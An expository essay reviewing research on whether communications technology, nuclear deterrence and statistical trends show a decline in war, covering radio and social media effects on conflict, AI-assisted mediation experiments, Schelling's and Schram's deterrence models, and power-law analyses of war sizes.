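| Internet | 13.1% | +1.5 percentage points |

If the effect of radio were causal, it would be very large, equal to about 40% of the average risk. But Bharati and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot fully rule out other explanations. For example, a government losing control of its territory may be unable to maintain transmitters, in which case conflict would reduce broadcasting. The radio data also run from 1960 to 2003 and the phone data from 1992 to 2016, so comparing radio with phones is partly comparing two periods.

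Reporting bias could explain some of the result for phones, since somebody is more likely to record the twenty-fifth death where there are more phones. It poorly explains the result for radio, which is in the opposite direction.

#### How the model works

Bharati and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which rulers and dissidents each divide their time between ordinary work and fighting over a prize R, such as oil revenue or foreign aid. If the dissidents spend a share e_D of their time fighting and the rulers spend e_G, the dissidents win with probability

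θe_D ÷ (θe_D + e_G).

Here θ is how effectively the dissidents fight compared with the rulers, and is at most 1. The dissidents don't know the size of the prize and believe it is δR, where δ lies between 0 and 1. If λ is the value of a unit of ordinary work, the dissidents will choose

e_D = δ²θR ÷ [λ(1 + δθ)²].

The model assumes that governments use broadcasting to make the prize look smaller, which lowers δ, and that phones help dissidents coordinate, which raises θ. Suppose the prize is worth twice as much as a unit of work (R/λ = 2) and θ is 0.5. Dissidents who know the true value of the prize spend 44% of their time fighting, but this falls to 16% if broadcasts convince them that it is worth half as much. If they know its true value and phones raise θ to 1, they spend 50% of their time fighting.

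This is almost the reverse of Fearon's argument that hidden information can stop two sides from finding a deal. In this model, the two sides cannot make a deal at all, so a government can reduce fighting by deceiving its opponents about what they would win. Fearon's argument fits better when rulers and rebels can negotiate, as they do in many civil wars.

### Understanding or state control?

The model gives a reason to doubt that the broadcast peace has much to do with understanding, but it depends on the assumption that governments deceive their listeners. Bharati and colleagues looked for further evidence in surveys of up to 156,000 people. People who used radio and television more often had more confidence in their government and were more satisfied with the political system, while people who used phones and the internet more often were slightly less satisfied. The differences were small.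 People who used radio and television daily were about 0.4 points more satisfied, on a scale from 1 to 10, than people who never used them.

This fits state control, but fits other explanations equally well. People who trust the government may choose to listen to its stations, and a government that provides good services may deserve their trust. The surveys measured attitudes to rulers, so they cannot show whether radio helped ethnic or religious groups understand each other better.

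The measure of conflict also matters, because fighting between a government and rebels counts towards the 25 deaths but the massacre of unarmed civilians does not. If a government uses radio to discourage rebellion and then persecutes people who can no longer resist, civil conflict will fall in these data even if total violence does not. Nazi Germany is an extreme example of a government using broadcasting in this way. Research that Danning cites found that Nazi radio increased denunciations of Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism, but had the opposite effect where antisemitism had been rare.

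Broadcasting can also reduce killing by giving fighters accurate information. Many members of the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group from Uganda, had been abducted as children and believed that the government army would kill them if they surrendered. Radio stations in central Africa broadcast messages telling them that they could surrender safely and go home. Alexander Armand and colleagues found that where these messages had better coverage, more fighters left and fewer people died.

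Governments can control two-way communication too. Weidmann describes research by Anita Gohdes, which found that internet blackouts in the Syrian civil war tended to come just before large government offensives, probably because they made it harder for the opposition to coordinate. He also describes his study with Espen Rød, which found that the authoritarian governments most afraid of free expression were more likely to expand internet access, perhaps because it helped them watch their citizens.

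Where broadcasting is associated with peace, the reason is probably state power more than mutual understanding. Radio has reduced violence most clearly when broadcasters gave people a specific reason to stop fighting. State stations are equally able to encourage violence.

### Facebook and ethnic violence

Myanmar is the most cited example of social media causing mass violence. In 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh, after years of hateful posts about them on Facebook. Most people in the country used the internet almost entirely through Facebook. According to Melbourne Asia Review, it had 21 million users there by January 2019 and more than 99% of the social media market. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that Facebook had "arguably helped fuel the ethnic cleansing", but that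 activists also used it to counter hate speech and promote democracy.

In *When Facebook Is the Internet* (2024), Tähtinen used differences in mobile coverage to compare places where people could and could not easily use Facebook. Ethnic conflict was generally no more likely or intense where people had access. The only exception was the Rohingya crisis, for which Tähtinen found suggestive evidence of a slightly higher probability of conflict. Another study, which Danning cites, found less violence in parts of Myanmar with better phone coverage.

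These results make it unlikely that Facebook set off fighting wherever it arrived. They are much weaker evidence on whether it contributed to the expulsion of the Rohingya, because the army did most of that. The soldiers came from all over the country, and hateful posts may have made the public more willing to support their attacks. Comparing districts with and without coverage would miss any effect Facebook had on the soldiers or on public support for them.

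The evidence is better for smaller attacks in Europe. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied attacks on refugees in Germany between 2015 and 2017. In weeks with more hostility to refugees on Facebook, attacks rose more in towns where many people used the platform. This difference disappeared during Facebook and local internet outages. Because outages have nothing to do with how people feel about refugees, the finding is fairly strong evidence that social media caused some of the attacks.

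Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that the social network VK increased ethnic hate crimes in Russia, but only in cities where nationalist parties had been popular before VK existed. Danning cites a similar result from the United States, where broadband internet increased racial hate crimes only in areas that were already more racist. Social media seem to increase violence more by helping hostile people find each other and act than by making peaceful places hostile.

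#### What happens when people leave Facebook

If Facebook generally made ethnic groups more hostile to each other, leaving it should improve their opinions of each other. Nejla Asimovic and colleagues tested this in Bosnia and Herzegovina in July 2019. They randomly assigned some of about 350 users to deactivate their accounts during the week commemorating the 1995 Srebrenica genocide, when posts about the war are common.

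In the Bosnian experiment, people who left Facebook for a week thought worse of other ethnic groups than those who stayed. The effect came mainly from people who lived among their own group. Facebook may have been one of the few places where they met people from other groups, or perhaps the conversations that replaced it were even more hostile. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Cyprus, which is divided between Greek and Turkish Cypriots, they found no clear effect overall. The Bosnian result is therefore not robust enough to show that Facebook improves ethnic relations, but neither experiment supports the idea that a week without Facebook improves them.

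The content of the feed may matter more than whether people use the platform. In an experiment published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used an AI model to identify hostile political posts on X and moved them up or down in the feeds of about 1,250 Americans. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. Germain Gauthier and colleagues reported in 2026 that switching Americans to X's own algorithm for seven weeks moved some of their opinions to the right, but did not significantly change how much they disliked the other party. Neither experiment measured violence, and both found small changes in attitudes over short periods in a country without a civil war.

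### AI as a mediator

Researchers have also begun to test whether AI can help opposed groups agree. In experiments that Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2024, small groups of British people wrote their views on divisive political questions. A language model then drafted a statement that the whole group might accept and revised it after their criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. Andrew Konya and colleagues used AI in a similar way with 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders during the war in Gaza. The process produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84% of the participants on each side supported. This was a harder test than a British policy debate, though these participants already wanted peace. Both studies measured agreement,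 which may do little to reduce violence unless the people who agree can influence the governments and armed groups that are fighting.

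## How are nuclear weapons supposed to prevent war?

Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, expected terrible weapons to do more for peace than peace campaigners could. In 1892 he met one such campaigner, the Austrian novelist Bertha von Suttner, in Zurich, shortly after she had attended a peace congress in Bern. *Alfred Bernhard Nobel and the Peace Prize* (Peter Nobel, 2001) repeats the usual account, in which Alfred told her, "My factories may put an end to war sooner than your congresses." He thought that once two army corps could annihilate each other in a second, civilised nations would disband their armies.

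Nobel had money at stake, as the promoters of the telegraph did. In 1887 he applied for a patent on a powerful and nearly smokeless gunpowder, and in 1894 he bought a Swedish gun factory. But Peter Nobel, a descendant of Alfred's brother, points out that Alfred was a pacifist before he met Suttner. Alfred also thought the best way to prevent war was for other nations to act together against any state that broke the peace, so he didn't rely on fear alone.

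Before nuclear weapons existed, some people hoped that other new weapons would prevent war. Richard Gatling patented his early machine gun in 1862 partly to show that war was futile. During the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, the novelist Wilkie Collins wrote that only a weapon able to annihilate everyone would frighten people into keeping the peace. In 1937 the inventor Nikola Tesla described a particle beam that he said would end all war.

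Machine guns and high explosives killed millions of soldiers in the First World War, but this took four years. No general could destroy an army corps in a second, so each government could keep hoping to win before its losses became unbearable.

In the 1920s and 1930s many people expected bombers to do what guns had not, which was to make a country surrender while its army was still fighting. Schelling explains in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that aircraft carrying ordinary explosives could not hurt a European country badly or quickly enough to do this. Germany's V-2 rockets could reach London, but each carried too little explosive to change the course of the war.

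Schelling also quotes a November 1934 speech in which Winston Churchill set out the later theory of deterrence almost completely. Churchill said that if two powers could do each other equal and hideous damage by some method of war, probably neither would use it, though he admitted that he could not prove this. He was roughly right about poison gas, which both sides stockpiled in the Second World War but neither used on the battlefields of Europe. Fear of retaliation deterred the use of gas, but it did not prevent a war that killed tens of millions of people by other means.

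### What nuclear weapons changed

Schelling thought a country could wipe out a whole nation without nuclear weapons, though people often say this power is what makes the weapons new. Japan was defenceless by August 1945, and he thought the United States could have exterminated its population with ordinary bombs, blockade and disease. It would have taken a long time, and he doubted that Americans would have had the persistence to go through with it once they had won.

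Nuclear weapons let a government do the damage of a long war within a day, so a leader who considers starting a nuclear war has to consider all of that damage beforehand. A slower war gives leaders time to stop, but they often don't use it. The First World War could have ended after the Battle of the Marne in September 1914, when Germany's plan for a quick victory failed. Instead, leaders accepted the losses a little at a time, and the war went on for another four years.

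Nuclear weapons also removed most of the protection that came from winning. In earlier wars, an army usually had to defeat the enemy's army before it could do much harm to enemy civilians. The victors could then do as they liked to the losers, who could do little in return. A state with nuclear missiles can destroy its enemy's cities even while its own army is collapsing.

In the bargaining model, nuclear weapons can make the costs of war much greater than the prize. Suppose state A has a 60% chance of winning a prize worth 1 from state B, and a nuclear war would cost each side 5. War is then worth −4.4 to A and −4.6 to B. A state that gives up the whole prize gets 0, so both sides prefer any settlement to fighting, and the bargaining range covers every possible division of the prize.

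Mistakes about military strength also matter less. If A's generals wrongly believe its chance of winning is 90%, they will value war at −4.1 instead of −4.4, which is still a disaster. With conventional costs of 0.1, the same mistake would raise A's estimate of war's value from 0.5 to 0.8, and A might reject a settlement it should have accepted.

These calculations assume that both states would suffer the full damage of a war, whichever attacked first. They also no longer show who will get what, because if each side would rather lose everything than fight, either could try to take everything.

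### Second strikes and mutual assured destruction

A state that could destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack would not have to fear retaliation, so it might attack. An enemy that expected this might attack first. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) analyses how a small initial chance of attack could grow as each side worries about what the other is worrying about. It compares this to a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

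The remedy is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after suffering a nuclear attack. It depends on how many weapons would survive, which can be far fewer than a state owns. Suppose two states each have 100 single-warhead missiles in fixed silos, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If one state fires all its missiles at the other's silos, it will have none left, while the other will still have about 20.

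Now suppose each missile carries three warheads. The attacker can send two warheads to every silo using only 67 missiles. Each silo has a 4% chance of surviving both (0.2 × 0.2), so the victim has about four missiles left and the attacker has 33. Striking first is now much more tempting, even though neither side has more missiles than before.

The United States first tried to protect its ability to retaliate by keeping about a third of its bombers ready to take off within fifteen minutes. From about 1960 it also had submarines that could launch nuclear missiles. An enemy can target silos and airfields in advance, but to prevent retaliation it would also have to find every submarine at sea at the same time.

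Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, called the goal "assured destruction". By the end of his term, he held that American forces should be able to absorb a surprise attack and still kill at least a fifth of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. When both sides can do this, it is called mutual assured destruction. Donald Brennan, a strategist who opposed the idea, chose the name because its initials spell MAD.

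Under mutual assured destruction, shelters and missile defences would save lives in a war, but they can make one more likely if they lead a government to think it could survive retaliation. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union therefore signed a treaty that strictly limited their defences against each other's missiles, in effect agreeing to leave their own people exposed.

### The credibility problem

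A second strike is a believable response to a nuclear attack, because a country that has already lost its cities has little left to protect. It is much harder to believe that a government would start a nuclear war over something smaller, knowing that the enemy could retaliate.

This was the main American problem in Europe. As *Credible Commitments* explains, the Soviet army was much stronger than NATO's conventional forces, so NATO would almost certainly have needed nuclear weapons to fight a general war there. The United States threatened to use them if the Soviet Union invaded. But once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, carrying out the threat would have been close to suicide. In 1961 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, asked President Kennedy whether he would really trade New York for Paris.

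An opponent can also use what strategists call salami tactics, making a series of gains that are each too small to justify the threatened response. No American president would have started a nuclear war over one closed road into West Berlin, or probably over the next one, so the Soviet Union might eventually have taken the city by closing one road at a time.

The problem comes from the same threat of damage that was supposed to keep the peace. If a war would do each side five times as much damage as the dispute is worth, each has a strong reason not to fight and knows that the other does too.

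### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling's answer was that a government can threaten to do something that might start a nuclear war by accident, rather than threatening to start one deliberately. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance" in a chapter of that name in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960. Sending troops into a crisis creates such a risk because officers misread orders, radar operators mistake birds for bombers, and a local commander may fire without permission. Schelling compared the tactic to rocking a small boat with two people in it. Neither would choose to drown, but the risk of the boat tipping over may make one of them give in.

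Suppose a state values West Berlin at 10 and puts the harm from a nuclear war at 1,000. It would never start that war on purpose to keep the city, but it might well accept a 0.5% risk of war, because the expected harm is only about 5. The highest risk it would accept is about 1% (10 ÷ 1,010). If its rival values Berlin at only 5, the rival should give up when the risk reaches about 0.5%. The side that cares more can therefore win, even if its army is weaker.

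This explains how about 12,000 American, British and French soldiers could help protect West Berlin, deep inside East Germany, although they could not have stopped a Soviet attack. They had stayed on as occupying forces after the Second World War. The Soviet Union could hardly have taken the city without killing Americans, and nobody could be sure what would happen after that.

But neither side knows exactly how much the other cares about the dispute, and both have reason to exaggerate. Each may raise the risk because it believes the other is about to give in, and sometimes a nuclear war will start by accident. Schelling's threat also works only if that danger is real. If engineers could make accidental nuclear war impossible, a nuclear power would again have to convince its enemies that it was willing to start a war that would destroy it.

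### Waltz's case for small arsenals

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, thought strategists had made deterrence too complicated. In a 1981 essay subtitled *More May Be Better*, he argued that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious because anyone can see what would happen if they were wrong. Leaders don't need to know who would win a nuclear war to fear it, whereas generals can disagree for months about who would win a conventional one.

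He also argued that a small arsenal is enough to deter an attack. An attacker has to be almost certain of destroying every weapon, since even a few surviving weapons could ruin several of its cities. For example, a government that would gain 10 by seizing a province and lose 1,000 if its neighbour retaliated should hold back unless it thinks the chance of retaliation is below about 1%. If the most it could lose was 20, in a conventional war, the same government would accept a one-in-three chance of defeat. Waltz concluded that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons to more countries might make the world more peaceful.

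The argument is persuasive for attacks that threaten a country's survival. It is weaker when the stakes are smaller, because the attacker may reasonably expect no nuclear response. The Cold War fits Waltz's theory only partly. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided fighting each other, but together they built well over 100,000 nuclear warheads and kept enormous conventional armies in Europe. Waltz regarded much of this as waste, but if both governments misunderstood their own weapons for forty years, it is hard to be confident that nuclear weapons make leaders think clearly.

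### Schram's model of conventional war under nuclear risk

The most developed recent version of Schelling's idea is a mathematical model in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025). In the model, two nuclear powers dispute a prize that both value, but not enough for either to launch a nuclear attack on purpose. One, the defender, chooses how large a conventional force to deploy, which determines its chance p of winning a conventional war. The other, the challenger, then decides whether to try to take the prize. If it does, the defender either gives way or fights.

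Once they fight, the war can end in two ways. At any moment there is a chance that it escalates by accident into a nuclear exchange, at a constant rate n. There is also a chance that one side wins conventionally, at a rate of

α ÷ [p(1 − p)],

where α measures how quickly conventional wars end in general. The product p(1 − p) is largest when the two sides are evenly matched and close to zero when one is much stronger, so lopsided wars end quickly. The chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is n divided by the sum of the two rates:

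n ÷ (n + α ÷ [p(1 − p)]).

With n = 0.1 and α = 1, numbers chosen only for illustration, the results are:

| Defender's chance of winning | Expected length of the war | Chance of a nuclear ending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 2.4% |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 2.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9% |

The chance that a war ends in nuclear conflict is n times the war's expected length, so a government that wants to avoid nuclear war should avoid long wars between evenly matched sides.

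#### Why there are fewer wars

To prevent a challenge, the defender needs enough forces to meet two conditions. It must be willing to fight, and war must be so unattractive to the challenger that it prefers to leave the prize alone. Let v be the value of the prize, c the cost of fighting per unit of time and N the cost of a nuclear exchange, and suppose for simplicity that these are the same for both sides. The defender is willing to fight if p is at least

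1 − αv ÷ (c + nN),

and the challenger stays away from a defender that will fight if p is at least

αv ÷ (c + nN).

The table below compares a valuable prize (v = 24) with a less valuable one (v = 12), with α = 1 and c = 30. In the cases with nuclear risk, n = 0.1 and N = 100 again.

| Prize | Nuclear risk | Defender will fight from | War deters the challenger from | Needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
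| High value | No | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| High value | Yes | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Low value | No | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Low value | Yes | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The two sides can go to war only if the defender is strong enough to be willing to fight but too weak to deter the challenger. For the valuable prize, p must be between 0.2 and 0.8 without nuclear risk, but between 0.4 and 0.6 with it. Schram proves that the same holds generally in the model, and that more nuclear risk makes conventional war less likely.

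Some of these wars disappear because fighting has become so dangerous that the defender lets the challenger take the prize. Churchill feared that a ban on nuclear weapons would bring peace through subjugation, but in this model a defender can also give way when both sides have them.

#### Why armies may have to grow

For the valuable prize, nuclear risk helps deter the challenger, so the defender can do so with a p of 0.6 instead of 0.8. Schram gives West Germany as an example. He argues that without nuclear weapons, NATO would have needed an even larger army to deter a Soviet invasion.

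For the less valuable prize, the effect reverses. The challenger does not want a war either, but it knows that the defender is now more afraid of one. The defender needs a better chance of winning before it will fight, so it has to raise p from 0.6 to 0.7. This contradicts Waltz's view that the threat of nuclear retaliation removes the need for large conventional forces. The defender may also decide that the extra soldiers cost too much and let the prize go, so a greater risk of nuclear war can make a successful grab more likely.

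An advantage of larger conventional forces, though, is that a defender can show a challenger its resolve before any fighting, by paying for more troops than a bluffer would be willing to buy. A government that instead signals its resolve by raising the nuclear risk has to be ready to go through with a dangerous war.

### Quick and brutal: Hungary in 1956

If war looks likely, the defender in Schram's model has a reason to make it short. A strong defender may send more troops than it would have without nuclear weapons, and a weak one may send fewer. In an earlier model by Robert Powell, more conventional force always raised the nuclear risk, so the model predicted only restraint.

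Schram's main historical case is the Hungarian Revolution of 1956. After revolutionaries drove out much of the communist leadership, Soviet leaders considered negotiating with the new prime minister, Imre Nagy. But in early November they sent 30,000 troops to surround Budapest, and crushed the revolution in about eight days. Roughly 2,500 Hungarians died. In the model, the Soviet Union was the defender, because it was restoring the previous order, and the West was a possible challenger. President Eisenhower's government had talked publicly of rolling back Soviet power in Eastern Europe. By winning quickly, Soviet leaders reduced the chance of a long conflict that might draw in the United States and turn nuclear.

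Schram quotes the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who later told his son that the Americans may have stayed out because "everything happened so quickly". This guess about American inaction does not show that Khrushchev acted fast because he feared nuclear war, since a government facing a revolution has many other reasons to hurry. Schelling read the crushing of Budapest as a punishment meant partly to frighten Poland and other neighbouring countries. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had said in late October that the United States did not regard these countries as potential military allies, so the Soviet Union had less reason to fear intervention than the model requires.

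Schram's other example is India's actions in Kashmir in August 2019. When India ended the special status of its part of the disputed region, it sent at least 40,000 extra soldiers and police, which left Pakistan with few ways to respond. Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, asked his critics whether he should go to war with India. But India also imposed curfews and shut down phones and the internet, which suggests it was at least as worried about Kashmiri protests as about Pakistan.

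A few chosen cases are a weak test of this part of the theory, because the model allows for both restraint and overwhelming force. The model also assumes that the risk of nuclear escalation depends on how long a war lasts, not on how violently it begins. Schram acknowledges that a larger first attack might itself raise that risk, and leaves the question for future research. If it does, a quick and massive attack could be the most dangerous choice.

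Still, the model includes a harm that a count of wars between great powers would miss. If nuclear risk did make the Soviet Union act more harshly in 1956, it helped the superpowers avoid fighting each other partly by making Hungarians suffer more.

### The nuclear taboo

Fear of retaliation cannot easily explain why nuclear powers have not used their weapons against countries that have none. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in the Korean or Vietnam wars, although neither North Korea nor North Vietnam had them.

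The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that American leaders were restrained by a taboo, which she defines as "a de facto prohibition against the first use of nuclear weapons". In her account, anti-nuclear movements and governments without nuclear weapons made using them shameful over the early decades of the Cold War, until leaders no longer saw it as a normal choice.

There is also a strategic explanation for why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam. Schram argues that using small ones would have raised the risk of a nuclear war with the Soviet Union or China, and the United States might then have been willing to continue only with even more conventional troops. Both theories predict that the United States would not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, so this case gives little reason to prefer one theory over the other.

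The taboo may also be weaker than the long record of non-use suggests. Joshua Schwartz argued in 2024 that it is a myth, because officials have seriously considered using nuclear weapons several times and polls in China, France, Israel, Britain and the United States have found majority or near-majority support for using them in some circumstances. Janina Dill, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that most people they surveyed in four Western-aligned nuclear states would support a nuclear strike if it was the most effective option, but support fell when many civilians would die. That looks more like a strong reluctance to kill civilians than a prohibition on the weapon. The taboo also hasn't faced its real test, because no nuclear state has yet had to choose between breaking it and being destroyed.

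The taboo and deterrence also work against each other. If every government were certain that nobody would use nuclear weapons, the weapons would deter no one. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, apparently without expecting a nuclear reply. The taboo may have made such a reply seem unlikely, or the attackers may have thought that Israel and Britain would not consider the territory worth one.

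A taboo on using nuclear weapons could explain why no government has used one since 1945, but it could not explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a conventional war with each other. Their leaders must have feared that such a war would become nuclear despite the taboo, or they must have had reasons for peace that had little to do with nuclear weapons.

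## Has war between major powers really declined since 1945?

There were more conflicts between states in 2025 than in any other year since 1946, yet no great power fought another. Whether war has declined therefore depends on which wars you count. Wars between great powers, wars between states in general and armed conflicts of all kinds have shown different trends since 1945, and people on both sides of the argument often use figures for one as evidence about another.

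### The latest counts

The Uppsala programme counts a conflict when a government fights another government or an organised armed group and at least 25 people die in battle within a year. It counted 65 conflicts in 2025, six more than in any earlier year, according to Rustad. They affected only 35 countries, because many of those countries had several at once. Thirteen of the conflicts reached the level of war, the most since 1992, Gunnarsson reports. About 153,000 people died in battle across the 65 conflicts. That was fewer than in 2021, 2022 or 2024, but the five years from 2021 to 2025 had more battle deaths than the previous twenty.

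Eight of the conflicts in 2025 were between states, up from two in 2023 and four in 2024. PRIO lists Russia and Ukraine, India and Pakistan, Afghanistan and Pakistan, Thailand and Cambodia, and several confrontations involving Israel, Iran, Yemen and the United States. They differed greatly in size. The war in Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people that year, while the fighting between India and Pakistan lasted four days. *Global trends in armed conflict*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, counts only six conflicts between states in 2025, but that is also double its figure for 2024. In 2026 the United States and Iran went to war.

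The total number of armed conflicts has not declined. Civil wars became more common until 1992, then less common, and then more common again after the Arab Spring of 2011, according to Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine.

### Richardson's model

It is harder to tell whether wars between states have become rarer or smaller, because a few enormous wars account for so many deaths. Most researchers start from a model by Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician who studied wars between 1820 and 1945 and proposed two rules.

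In one model, which statisticians call a Poisson process, wars begin at random at a constant average rate. A new war is then equally likely every year, however long peace has lasted, just as a die is no more likely to show a six after a long run without one.

The other rule is that the sizes of wars follow a power law. The probability that a war kills x people is proportional to

x^(−α),

where α is a constant that determines how quickly large wars become rare. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, estimates that α is about 1.53 for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Above that size, the chance that a war reaches at least x deaths is (7,061 ÷ x)^0.53, so a war ten times as large is only about 3.4 times as rare. Of every 100 wars with more than 10,000 battle deaths, about 30 would pass 100,000, nine would pass a million and two or three would pass ten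 million.

Larger wars are rarer, but their size grows faster than their rarity, so a few wars account for most of the deaths. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020) examined 570 wars from 1816 to 2007, including civil wars. They averaged about 80,000 battle deaths, but only 9% exceeded that average. Clauset compares this to a country where people have the same average height as Americans but heights follow a power law. Most people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring them one at a time could go a long while without meeting a giant, and might conclude that people were shrinking.

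The model in which wars start at random at a constant rate is only approximate. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) found that the gaps between conflicts of the same two states follow a power law, so the two tend to fight in bursts separated by long quiet periods. Conflicts can still appear to start at a constant random rate when many pairs of states are counted together.

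### Clauset's test

Clauset tested whether Richardson's rules could have produced the pattern of wars after 1945 without any change in how wars begin or grow. He used the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War dataset, which most researchers use. He defined large wars as the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

| Wars that began in | Large wars | Average interval |
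|---|---|---|
| 1823–1913 | 9 | 10.1 years |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Before 1940, a large war began every 6.2 years on average. Afterwards, large wars began about half as often, but most of that difference comes from the exceptional violence between 1914 and 1939. Large wars were only slightly rarer after 1940 than they had been before 1914.

Clauset then simulated many alternative histories. He kept the starting year of each of the 95 wars but drew its size at random from the full list, so the chance of a large war never changed. In 62% of these histories, some period was at least as long and quiet as the real one, with five or fewer large wars in 64 years. Even a period as violent as 1914 to 1939 appeared in about 11%. In this model, a war as deadly as the Second World War happens about once every 161 years, so eighty years without one is more likely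 than not.

The 62% is the chance of finding such a quiet period anywhere in 181 years if the rate of large wars never changed, not the probability that the peace after 1945 was luck. Testing only the years after 1939 gives more reason to suspect a change. At the earlier rate of one every 6.2 years, about ten large wars should have begun between 1940 and 2003, and a random process with that rate would produce five or fewer only about 5% of the time. But this calculation exaggerates the evidence for a decline, because people chose to start counting in 1940 after seeing how terrible the preceding years had been.

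Clauset also estimated that the pattern would have to last about another century from 2003 to become statistically significant if large wars kept occurring every 12.8 years. With no large wars at all, it would have taken only a few decades less, and the war in Ukraine has since ruled out that possibility.

The test would need another century of data to confirm that large wars have become half as common, so its failure to find a decline is weak evidence that none took place. Clauset accepts that the process that produces wars may have changed, and concludes only that any change cannot have been dramatic.

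Richardson's two rules fit the whole period from 1823 to 2003, even though the telegraph, radio, aircraft and nuclear weapons all arrived during it and the number of states and people grew enormously. This is hard to reconcile with the view that technology transformed war, and Clauset calls it a mystery. He suggests that wars may have become rarer in Europe but more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, leaving the world total almost unchanged. Wars may have been displaced from Europe to these regions, or the two changes may have offset each other by coincidence.

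### The case for a decline

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case that war has declined, as part of a broader argument that violence of nearly every kind has fallen. His main evidence on war was the Long Peace between the great powers and the fall in conflict after the Cold War, which he called the New Peace. He never claimed that the decline was steady or permanent. He accepted Richardson's power law and wrote that a war with 100 million deaths was very unlikely but not unthinkable.

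There was good evidence for both parts when he wrote. *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle* (Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett, 2006) found that a person's risk of dying in battle fell significantly after the Second World War and again after the Cold War. But the New Peace now seems to be over. According to PRIO, every year since 2013 has been more violent than almost every earlier year since the Cold War.

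The political scientist Bear Braumoeller became one of Pinker's main critics. In 2013 he argued that the recent absence of big wars was probably a statistical accident, and that we would have to wait until 150 years after the last major war to be sure, according to Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*. According to a review of his later book, published by PRIO, Braumoeller argues fairly convincingly that states have not steadily become less likely to start conflicts, but his argument that the sizes of wars have stayed the same is much weaker.

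#### Looking for the year when war changed

In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, the Oslo researchers Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) used the same 95 wars as Clauset but searched for the year in which the size of wars changed most. They found that 1950 was the most likely year. Nygård told Apollon that wars after the Korean War had killed a quarter as many people as wars before it.

The date is much less certain than this suggests. In an earlier analysis on a University of Oslo blog, Hjort found the clearest break in February 1965, during the Vietnam War. He estimated that before then, about 35% of wars with more than 7,061 battle deaths would reach at least ten times that number, compared with about 12% afterwards. The p-value was 0.007, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference between two periods chosen in advance. But Hjort had chosen 1965 because the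 difference was greatest there, which makes a low p-value much easier to get. A method that did not assume a particular year gave no significant result, and a version designed to be more sensitive gave a p-value of 0.06.

*Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan and colleagues, 2019) included civil and colonial wars and found more possible breaks, around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994. *Pi-Change* (2026) re-analysed similar data with a method that assumes from the start that the two world wars are likely turning points. It kept the two main breaks and dropped several others, but that assumption favoured this result.

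These studies make it fairly likely that wars between states became smaller at some time between 1945 and 1965. They are less useful for explaining why, because nuclear weapons, the Cold War alliances and the United Nations all appeared within a few years of each other.

#### Wars missing from the record

The Correlates of War list makes the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was. For most of that century, it includes a war only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. It therefore lists no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and it leaves out the Opium Wars between Britain and China.

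*After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, instead uses Project Mars, a list of 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011. The list includes any war in which organised armies fought directly and at least 500 soldiers died, whether or not both sides were states. The two lists give almost opposite pictures of the nineteenth century.

| Nineteenth century compared with the period after 1950 | Correlates of War | Project Mars |
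|---|---|---|
| New wars per year | About half as many | Nearly twice as many |
| Battle deaths per year | Just under a third | More than two thirds |
| Battle deaths per year, relative to world population | Slightly lower | More than twice as high |

In the Mars data, an average of 1.34 wars began each year up to 1950. At that rate, about 82 should have begun between 1951 and 2011, but only 49 did. If the rate had not changed, the probability of so few would be less than 0.0001. Of the wars that killed more than 4,178 people, the median, 28 began instead of the expected 40 or so, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. Spagat and colleagues found no clear decline in the deadliest quarter of wars, but they calculated that their method would probably miss a moderate one. Even for wars above the median size, it would detect a real 30% fall less than half the time.

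This is the best evidence that conventional war became less frequent after 1950. It is strongest for small and medium wars, but the largest wars cause most of the deaths. The data also end in 2011, before the war in Ukraine. Spagat and colleagues calculated that four more wars within twenty years, each deadly enough to rank in the top quarter, would make some of their results for larger wars statistically insignificant.

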